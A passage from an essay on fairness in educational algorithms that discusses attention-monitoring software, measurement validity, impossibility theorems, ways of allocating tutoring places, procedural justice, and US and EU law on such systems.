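Attention can't be observed directly, so to train its software the company probably paid people to watch videos of pupils and label each minute "attentive" or "inattentive". The 90 per cent figure would then measure how often the software agrees with those labels.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used in its place. One of its examples is software that selects American patients for extra care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most. Black patients had had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. A check on how accurately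 the software predicted costs could have missed the problem, because the mistake was choosing to predict costs.

Some models rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Suppose the people who labelled the videos counted looking at the screen as attention. Ruth often looks away while she works out what an English sentence means, and a classmate stares at the screen while thinking about football. The software's ratings match the labels for both pupils and are wrong about both. If every group has the same number of pupils like these, comparing groups won't reveal the mistake.

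But this is a reason to measure attention better, and Jacobs and Wallach suggest ways to check a measurement. The school could ask whether the readings agree with other evidence of attention, such as what pupils remember from the lesson, and whether they mostly reflect something else, such as sitting still. Part of the remedy is technical, but people would still have to agree on whether a pupil who listens while drawing is paying attention.

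Better labels don't help when a reading is accurate but the behavior it records has an unjust cause. Ruth may really have stopped listening because the school gave her no help with English and she can't follow the lesson. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the related point that individual fairness can reproduce unfairness if its measure of similarity reflects past privilege. Whether the reading harms Ruth depends on how the teacher uses it. Giving her a bad mark for inattention would blame her for the school's failure, but offering to explain the sentence again would not.

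### A purpose schools shouldn't have

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, object to software that detects pupils' emotions and nudges them into states its designers think are good for learning. They would object even if the software were perfectly accurate. They compare it to ClassDojo, an app that lets teachers award points for good behaviour, and argue that ideas about good behaviour already count against Black, disabled and LGBTQ+ pupils.

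A simpler argument against constantly monitoring pupils doesn't depend on which of them lose most. Schools should help pupils learn to manage their own attention, but constant monitoring teaches them to look attentive instead.

Most teachers would accept the claim about what schools should do, though a six-year-old needs more outside help than a sixteen-year-old. The claim about what monitoring teaches needs evidence, and a survey of 132 Australian university students provides some. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed the students videos of imaginary systems that offered help to a struggling student. Agreement that the system could make learning easier averaged 3.60 on a five-point scale when the videos didn't mention sensing, and 2.56 when students knew that it was tracking their eyes or faces. Agreement that it would make them anxious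 rose from 3.03 to 4.22. One student wrote, "I have to act and force myself to look more attentive".

The students were all adults, none of them used a real system, and they always saw the videos with sensing last, which may have exaggerated the difference. The survey is good evidence that students dislike being watched, but much weaker evidence that they would learn less.

Teachers have always watched pupils and told them to pay attention, so it can't be wrong simply to want pupils to attend. The software differs in how much it watches and what it can keep. A teacher with 30 pupils looks at each of them now and then and soon forgets most of what she saw, while the software could record every minute for years. But the school could also delete the names and just show the teacher, after the lesson, when half the class had drifted off. She could use that to improve the lesson. The cameras and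 error rates would be the same, yet the use would be much easier to defend. (Emotions are a separate matter in the European Union, which bans software that infers them in schools, with narrow exceptions.)

Madaio and colleagues also criticise research on fairness in education for assuming that the technology is beneficial and asking only how to share the benefits. The criticism is fair here because, as Han and colleagues note, sensing systems still lack strong evidence that they work, and there are no benefits to share if the software helps nobody.

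### Reasons, appeals and consent

Suppose Ruth gets a detention because the software flagged her 15 times in one lesson, and she says she was listening. She can reasonably ask why the school thinks otherwise and how she can challenge the decision. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out that fairness also covers procedures and how people treat each other, while technical work has concentrated on who gets what.

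Narayanan thinks a lack of such protections explains many of the worst cases. In the Netherlands, a scandal over software used to accuse people of welfare fraud led the government to resign in 2021. He finds that getting organisations to offer real appeals has been much harder than getting them to fix statistical gaps. Appeals need staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save on staff.

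An appeal could also conflict with Ruth's privacy. Somebody would have to keep the video and watch it to show that she was listening at 10.14. If the school deletes the video at once, she has no evidence. The school could largely avoid this conflict by never punishing anyone because of a flag, since she would then have much less to appeal against.

Han and colleagues showed students pairs of ethical concerns and asked which worried them more. Students picked having no choice about the technology in about 78 per cent of the comparisons that included it, and losing control of private information in 70 per cent. Unequal treatment came last of the six concerns, at 36 per cent. These results show that students can object strongly to a system for reasons that have little to do with gaps between groups. They don't show that equal treatment matters least, because people who don't expect discrimination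 may not worry about it. Everyone in the sample spoke English as a first language, so none of them was in Ruth's position.

University students can at least drop a course, but children have to go to school. A six-year-old can't understand what a company might do with recordings of her face. A fifteen-year-old may understand but worry about what her teacher will think if she refuses to be recorded. Parents can decide for them, but if the parents of three pupils refuse, the school has to seat those three out of the camera's view, and everyone will know who they are.

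Schools do many things without children's consent, such as teaching them fractions, so the lack of consent doesn't settle whether monitoring is justified. But the school has to show that monitoring is good for pupils, because it can't claim that they agreed to it.

Perhaps pupils are also owed a human relationship, and a teacher who relies on flags may stop looking at the class herself. The survey gives this argument mixed support. When the system used no sensing, students expected to feel much more anxious if it sent a teacher to help them than if it showed a hint on the screen (3.84 against 2.22). Their comments suggest that they mainly disliked having a teacher called without their permission and in front of other people. "I want to choose when I feel that I need help", one wrote. A pupil could want a teacher who knows her well without wanting that teacher at her desk every time she gets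 stuck.

### Equal errors in unequal schools

Suppose two schools use the software. Hill School has classes of 20 and permanent teachers. Vale School has classes of 32 and a new supply teacher every few weeks. Pupils are inattentive 20 per cent of the time at Hill and 40 per cent at Vale, and the software's error rates are the same at both. The software is working properly, but Vale's pupils are still getting a worse education.

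Madaio and colleagues argue that educational AI can reproduce structural injustice "regardless of the parity of their models' performance". Structural injustice is disadvantage that institutions and ordinary practices produce together, even if nobody intends it. Eynon adds that people doing technical work tend to accept the status quo and look for the fault in a particular model, as if removing that model would fix the problem.

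Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace this to the way computer scientists simplify problems. They draw a boundary around the software and leave out the people and institutions on the other side. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow, and the attention software could fall into all of them:

- **Framing:** the model leaves out what teachers do after a flag.
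- **Portability:** a school uses software built for lectures in a discussion class, where pupils *should* be looking at each other.
- **Formalism:** the company treats equal error rates as the full meaning of fairness.
- **Ripple effect:** pupils change their behaviour and learn to stare at the screen.
- **Solutionism:** Vale buys software when what it needs is permanent teachers.

Narayanan describes a real case of the framing problem. When judges in Kentucky started using risk scores in bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The overall gap appeared because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones, which nobody could have predicted from the scores alone.

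But leaving unequal schools as they were doesn't make software unjust, any more than it makes a new roof unjust. The argument also needs the premise that the software makes the inequality worse or delays something better. Sometimes it will, for instance if Vale pays for it by not hiring a teacher. Madaio and colleagues give a related example from the 2010s, when American federal funding encouraged schools to test pupils continually by computer. Gaps in internet access and equipment mostly affected pupils who were already disadvantaged.

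It is harder to show that software delays reform. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage" when the algorithm itself distracts from a deeper problem, but he concedes that it is difficult to test whether small improvements hold back larger ones. Small improvements could also lead to larger ones. A chart showing that Vale's pupils lose attention twice as often as Hill's might help Vale's head teacher get more money. The structural argument is therefore a good reason to look at what each school would do without such software, but it doesn't show that schools in general should refuse it.

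### The case for formal methods

A computer scientist could accept most of these criticisms and still think that schools need more formal analysis, not less.

Exact definitions expose hidden disagreements. ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS could both have kept calling their own view "fair" if nobody had written down the formulas. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), a survey of criticisms of the field, concludes that many of the limits belong to the ethical idea of fairness in general, and that formal work forces people to think harder about what they mean by it. Institutions without algorithms often avoid doing so. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who observed that officials rarely agree on their values before choosing a policy. Instead, they look for a policy they can all accept, perhaps for different reasons. If Price and Lowe had to write down how many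 false flags they would tolerate to regain a minute of attention, they would soon find out whether they disagreed.

This advantage has limits. Lindblom thought people often can't rank their values until they face a particular choice, so a number written down in advance may be little more than a guess. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that expressing a debate about values in mathematics can hide it from the people it affects most. Ruth's parents can join an argument about whether the school should film her, but probably not one about the weight on a fairness penalty.

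As with essay marking, software is easier to audit than teachers. Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in centralised automated systems, and he credits public scrutiny with some successes. Amazon scrapped software for screening CVs after finding it was biased by gender, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor areas.

Someone has to audit a system for bias, and Eynon writes that very few educational products have online advertising that mentions bias checks. An audit can also check for bias without checking whether the product works. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance.

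Refusing software isn't automatically the fair choice, because it doesn't remove bias either. If the school doesn't buy it, teachers will go on deciding who isn't listening. Holstein and Doroudi report that teachers often show bias when they assess the written work of pupils from marginalised groups, and a teacher who expects trouble from certain boys may watch them more closely. The algorithm that placed students in New York's community colleges was far from perfect, but it was fairer than the test it replaced.

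Even with the attention software, the teacher would still decide which flagged pupils to tell off, so her bias could return. The school has other options, such as a short quiz at the end of each lesson, which would show who had followed it without filming anyone.

A wider technical model could include more of what the critics care about. Narayanan himself wants researchers to model whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", including staff, appeals and costs. He cites a study in which measuring how much people value liberty strengthened the objection to the software. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People thought even short periods in jail so bad that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention.

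A school could do something similar. Suppose the flags win back 3 minutes of attention per pupil in each lesson, and the two false flags cost half a minute each. If being watched for a minute is as bad as losing *w* minutes of attention, the net benefit of a 50-minute lesson is

3 − 1 − 50w

This is positive only if *w* is below 0.04, so the school should use the software only if it thinks being watched for 25 minutes is less bad than losing one minute of attention.

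Formal methods can account for privacy and, in the same way, for the cost of appeals. They can also include absolute rights, as limits that no benefit may override. But the formula doesn't justify choosing one value of *w* over another, or weighing privacy against benefits rather than treating it as a right. It also doesn't determine who should make these choices, and pupils may well think that they should.

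### What the impossibility theorems don't show

Fairness could still have a technical definition despite the impossibility theorems, though some people take them as proof that it can't. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) describes the result as showing that no algorithm can satisfy "all desirable mathematical definitions of fair decision-making", which is right except when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. But definitions can also conflict because some of them are wrong. If one pupil defines a triangle as a shape with three sides and another says four, no shape satisfies both, but triangles are still easy to define. Hedden may be right that none of the criteria he examined is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration. In that case, the theorems would show only that a fair system can have unequal error rates.

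Even if fairness required both calibration and equal error rates, it would still have a technical definition, namely that a system is fair if it meets both conditions. That definition would be exact, though hardly any system would satisfy it.

The conclusion follows from the theorems only with a further premise about how people choose between the criteria. A modest version, which seems true, is that the choice takes a value judgement that can't be settled using scores, outcomes and group labels. Hedden defends his view with an imaginary case about coins, not with data. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also appeals to values when it objects that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Jacobs and Wallach say the whole debate is really about what fairness is, although it seems to be about formulas.

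A stronger version is that no argument could show one criterion to be correct. The theorems don't establish this, and neither does disagreement among philosophers, since people have disagreed for centuries about questions that turned out to have answers. The modest version is enough to show that we can't choose a definition using statistics alone, but we would need the stronger one to conclude that no definition is correct.

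A better argument against purely statistical definitions is that a rule that uses only scores, outcomes and labels ignores whether a school's low scorers had a mathematics teacher. Anyone who thinks this matters to fairness must think the rule is incomplete. This argument doesn't depend on the theorems, and it would hold even if the base rates were equal and all the criteria agreed, as they do about the monitoring software.

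## Ways of choosing between conceptions of fairness

Schools have to act while people still disagree about fairness. Suppose a district can pay for 300 pupils to have a reading tutor next year, and several thousand pupils could use one. It is considering three plans. (The figures are invented.)

| Tutor the pupils who... | Total gain in reading points | Pupils who reach the district's standard | Gain for the 300 weakest readers |
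|---|---|---|---|
| are furthest behind | 1,200 | 20 | 1,200 |
| are just below the standard | 1,500 | 150 | 0 |
| would gain the most | 2,400 | 40 | 0 |

The district could weigh the values at stake, set up a procedure that people accept as fair, or look to the law for an answer.

### Weighing and ranking values

In *Educational Goods*, Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues (2020) summarise a four-step method from their book of the same name. Decision-makers identify the values at stake, work out which feasible options might promote them, use the evidence to judge each option by those values, and choose the one with the best expected outcome overall.

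The method comes with a list of values. *Educational goods* are the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that help pupils and other people live well. They support the capacities to earn a living, think for oneself, take part in democracy, treat others as moral equals, have healthy relationships and find personal fulfilment. Three further values, adequacy, equality and benefiting the less advantaged, concern who gets these goods. Other values can compete with education, such as the pleasures of childhood, parents' interests, respect for democratic processes, freedom to choose a home and a job, and the other things that money spent on education could buy.

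The list is useful because it draws attention to harms that a table of reading scores leaves out. If tutoring replaces music lessons, some pupils may lose what they most enjoy at school. *Educational goods and values*, an earlier article by Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, gives the example of frequent testing that raises achievement but makes some children very anxious. A school might reasonably accept lower achievement to spare them that anxiety.

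The choice is easy when the evidence shows that one option works and the other doesn't, as with the two hypothetical reading programmes in Brookings' *evidence should inform but not drive decision making*. But if one programme works better for some pupils than for others, the choice also depends on whose progress matters most. The district has this harder problem, because the second plan is best for adequacy, the first for benefiting the less advantaged, and the third for total gain.

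To combine these values, the district could count each point gained by the 300 weakest readers as *w* points, and add *k* points for each pupil who reaches the standard. The three plans are then worth

Furthest behind: 1,200w + 20k

Just below the standard: 1,500 + 150k

Largest gains: 2,400 + 40k

If *w* is 2.5 and *k* is 10, the totals are 3,200, 3,000 and 2,800, so the first plan ranks highest. With the same *w*, the second ranks highest if *k* is 12. The third ranks highest if *w* is 2 and *k* is 5. None of these weights is obviously unreasonable, and Brighouse and colleagues say they "offer no guidance for weighing values".

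This is a serious gap, but the method can still improve decisions. A district that looked only at how many pupils reached the standard would choose the second plan and might never notice that its weakest readers got nothing. In *Educational Goods*, Education Next's review of the book, a former state education commissioner writes that his time in office would have benefited from distinguishing "data driven" decisions from those based on values and informed by data.

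Brighouse suggests ranking values instead of giving them numbers. On Crooked Timber, he argues that there are many moral considerations and some outrank others, so we shouldn't look for one principle that balances them all. He puts educational equality below family life, safety from injury and the interests of those with the worst prospects. Tutoring threatens neither family life nor anyone's safety, so the ranking seems to favour the first plan.

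It does so only if the weakest readers are also the pupils with the worst prospects in life. A weak reader with a rich and supportive family may have better prospects than an average reader in foster care. The district also has to decide how strict the ranking is. Under a completely strict ranking, a gain of one point for the worst-off pupil would outweigh 2,400 points for everyone else. Brighouse thinks schools should give priority to low achievers but leave some room for helping others, and he warns that a vague commitment to "equity" can let districts get away with doing very little for low achievers. A district that leaves some room has to decide how much, which is much the same problem as choosing *w*.

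### Changing the decision itself

Brighouse and colleagues assume that the people using their method can do little to change the society around the schools. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks such assumptions make the impossibility theorems seem to leave no way forward. He argues, in a passage quoted in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), that in an unequal society "decisions based in formal equality are guaranteed to produce ...". In his view, reformers should therefore look beyond the decision itself, at what causes the differences between groups and what happens to people when the decision goes against them.

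For university admissions, this means reducing racial gaps in schooling and making a good life less dependent on a degree. For the tutoring budget, it might mean hiring permanent reading teachers in the schools where most pupils fall behind, and no longer using reading scores to keep pupils out of other courses. Green would consider such reforms before asking whether software can help. Software might be more useful for finding schools without enough reading teachers than for ranking pupils.

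If the same share of every group fell behind in reading, the theorems would no longer apply, and a test could satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. Lowering the stakes would not remove the conflict between the two criteria. The district would still miss struggling pupils in one group more often than in another, but being missed would do them less harm.

Another way to change the decision is to let software decide only some cases. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of responses to the theorems, describes systems that pass the remaining cases to a person. If the groups have equal base rates among the cases the software keeps, it can satisfy all the criteria for those cases.

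The advanced class example shows a drawback of letting software decide some cases and leaving the rest to teachers. Each group had 100 pupils, with 50 high scorers in group A and 25 in group B. In both groups, 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers would pass. Suppose the software decides on 25 high and 25 low scorers from each group and admits the high scorers. All its figures are then equal for the two groups. But the teachers must decide on the remaining 50 pupils in each group, and the base rates for these pupils are 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, further apart than the original 50 and 35 per cent. The theorems apply to teachers too, so this arrangement makes the software look fair by giving the teachers a harder version of the problem.

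Removing the causes of unequal base rates is more promising, but it takes time. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, is cautiously optimistic that collective efforts could eventually make it possible to satisfy both kinds of criteria. No law of logic or nature requires groups to have different base rates. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, accept this but think it resolves less of the problem than it seems. Equal base rates are easiest to reach in a small, local population, and a district might reasonably prefer a programme that covers more pupils even if the groups in it have different base rates. Erman and colleagues also ask what the second-best option is until base rates are equal.

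The district has to answer that question by September. If each place costs $1,500, the 300 places cost $450,000, which might pay for six reading teachers. The teachers could keep many children from falling behind over the next decade, but a twelve-year-old who can't read now may leave school before they make much difference.

Green's approach doesn't avoid the dispute between conceptions of fairness, because people have to agree on which differences are unjust before they can remove them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that how we measure structural injustice depends on the theory of distributive justice we choose. An egalitarian might object to any reading gap between rich and poor pupils, while someone who believes in adequacy would object only if some pupils were below the standard.

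It is still good advice to a legislature, which can change far more than a head teacher can. The narrower and wider approaches are also compatible. Sahlgren argues in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* that they address different questions and can complement each other. The district could check this year's list for gaps between groups and use next year's budget to hire teachers.

### Agreeing on a procedure

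People who can't agree on the best plan may still agree on how to choose one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a well-known version of this idea for health insurers and hospitals, which also have to ration what they provide. Their version, *accountability for reasonableness*, has four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their reasons. Those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. People must be able to challenge decisions, and decision-makers must be willing to revise them in light of new evidence. Finally, someone must make sure that the first three conditions are met.

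A district that followed this approach would publish its plan and the reasons for it. It could choose pupils because they are furthest behind or because they would gain the most, since both reasons are relevant, but not because their parents complained. The conditions therefore rule out favouritism but don't determine whether need or benefit should take priority.

An outcome can be fair solely because the procedure that produced it was fair. John Rawls called this *pure procedural justice* and gave the example of a series of fair bets, where any resulting distribution is fair because nobody cheated. A lottery for the tutoring places would be similar if all the pupils had equally good claims to them. But most people think a pupil who can't read has a stronger claim than one who reads well. If they are right, a procedure can produce the wrong result, even if everyone ought to accept its authority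 for now.

San Francisco's school assignment system is an example of a carefully designed procedure that went wrong. From 2011, the school district asked families to rank the schools they wanted and used an algorithm to assign places. If a school had too many applicants, the algorithm gave priority to some children, including those from neighbourhoods with low test scores. The designers wanted the system to be transparent and to give families fair access to schools across the city.

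In 2018, the school board voted to replace its school assignment system. Samantha Robertson, Tonya Nguyen and Niloufar Salehi found in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) that the system relied on mistaken assumptions about families. To benefit from it, parents had to learn about many schools, work out what they wanted and be able to get their child to a school across town, which was harder for those with less time and money. The algorithm could follow its rules perfectly and still serve these families badly, because it could only use the rankings they submitted.

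Robertson and colleagues recommend continual, direct engagement with the people a system affects. That seems right, and San Francisco's decision to change course suggests that families' complaints can have some effect. But engagement has the same weakness as the algorithm if it mainly reaches parents with time to take part. A meeting about the tutoring budget held in English on a Tuesday evening might attract few parents of recent arrivals.

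Appeals can also favour the families who find them easiest to use. Suppose the district keeps 40 of its 300 places for appeals. It gets 60 appeals from the better-off half of families and 20 from the rest, and grants half of each group's appeals. The panel treats both groups alike, but 30 of the 40 places go to the better-off. The district could reduce this problem by letting teachers appeal for pupils, providing interpreters, or automatically reviewing every case close to the cutoff.

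A fair procedure therefore partly shifts the dispute to who should take part. People may disagree about whether parents should vote on the tutoring plan or only comment on it, and whether pupils should have a say. If every family has one vote and most children read well, their families could vote to spend the money on their own children. To prevent that, the district would have to give weaker readers' families more influence or protect some claims from being outvoted, and either choice needs a reason from outside the procedure.

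Procedures are still worthwhile. People can often agree more easily that parents should see the reasons for a decision than on a value for *w*. Taking part may also matter in itself. Brighouse and colleagues note that some people think citizens are owed respect for democratic processes, whether or not this improves their lives. If the district publishes its reasons and results, people who lost the argument this year can use them to argue for a different plan next year.

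### What American law forbids

Law can protect some claims from being overridden by a vote, and it gives a school district a definite rule to follow until a court or legislature changes it. In the United States, the main dispute is whether discrimination requires intent.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every public school district. Suppose the tutoring programme accepts only pupils whose parents apply online, and few Black families apply. Under a rule about intent, the online requirement is unlawful only if the district adopted it at least partly because it would exclude Black pupils. Under a rule about effects, the district would have to show a good educational reason for requiring online applications, and could still lose if another method would work as well and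 exclude fewer Black pupils.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. That left federal agencies to enforce their regulations on discriminatory effects. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make such enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI regulations on these effects. The repeal covered only programmes the department funds and didn't change state law. Illinois, for example, lets people sue public bodies over unjustified racial effects.

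The courts have also limited what a district can do to close racial gaps. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". The ruling was about universities, but in 2007 the Court had struck down two districts' plans that used individual pupils' race to assign them to schools. A district that set a lower threshold for Black pupils to get a tutor would therefore very probably lose in court.

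It is less clear how far the 2023 ruling extends to rules that don't mention race. In February 2025, the Education Department told schools that the ruling's reasoning applied widely, and that they could break the law by using neutral information as a substitute for race. A federal judge struck down this guidance in August 2025, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. Districts still commonly choose pupils by reading score or family income.

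A rule about intent is close to formal equality, since it forbids the district to treat anyone worse because of race. A rule about effects goes further and requires the district to justify a gap it didn't intend. Neither rule settles whether the district should help the pupils who are furthest behind or those who would gain the most. Other federal laws settle some cases. They protect children with disabilities and require schools to take appropriate action to help pupils overcome language barriers. If Ruth went to school in this district, it would owe her some help with English however she ranked for tutoring, though the law doesn't specify how many hours.

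### What European law regulates

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates particular uses of software. It lists four uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning pupils to one
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including to steer their learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or be able to access
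- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

A European district that used AI to assess pupils' reading and steer the weakest towards tutors would probably be covered by the Act. The company behind the software would have to manage the software's risks, check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design it so that people can oversee it. A public school would also have to assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, which serves much the same purpose as Daniels and Sabin's demand for reasons.

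Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses on the Act's list, including the four in education.

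Since February 2025, the EU has banned schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers software that infers pupils' interest or attention, but not software that only tracks where a pupil is looking during an online exam. Equal error rates across groups wouldn't make the banned software lawful, so here the law treats a use as wrong in itself.

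For high-risk software, by contrast, the Act doesn't specify which statistical definition of fairness to use or how large a gap to allow. It also leaves the district to choose between need, risk and benefit. Its high-risk duties apply only to AI, so they wouldn't apply if an official sorted pupils by reading score in an ordinary spreadsheet and gave tutors to the bottom 300, even if AI would have chosen the same pupils.
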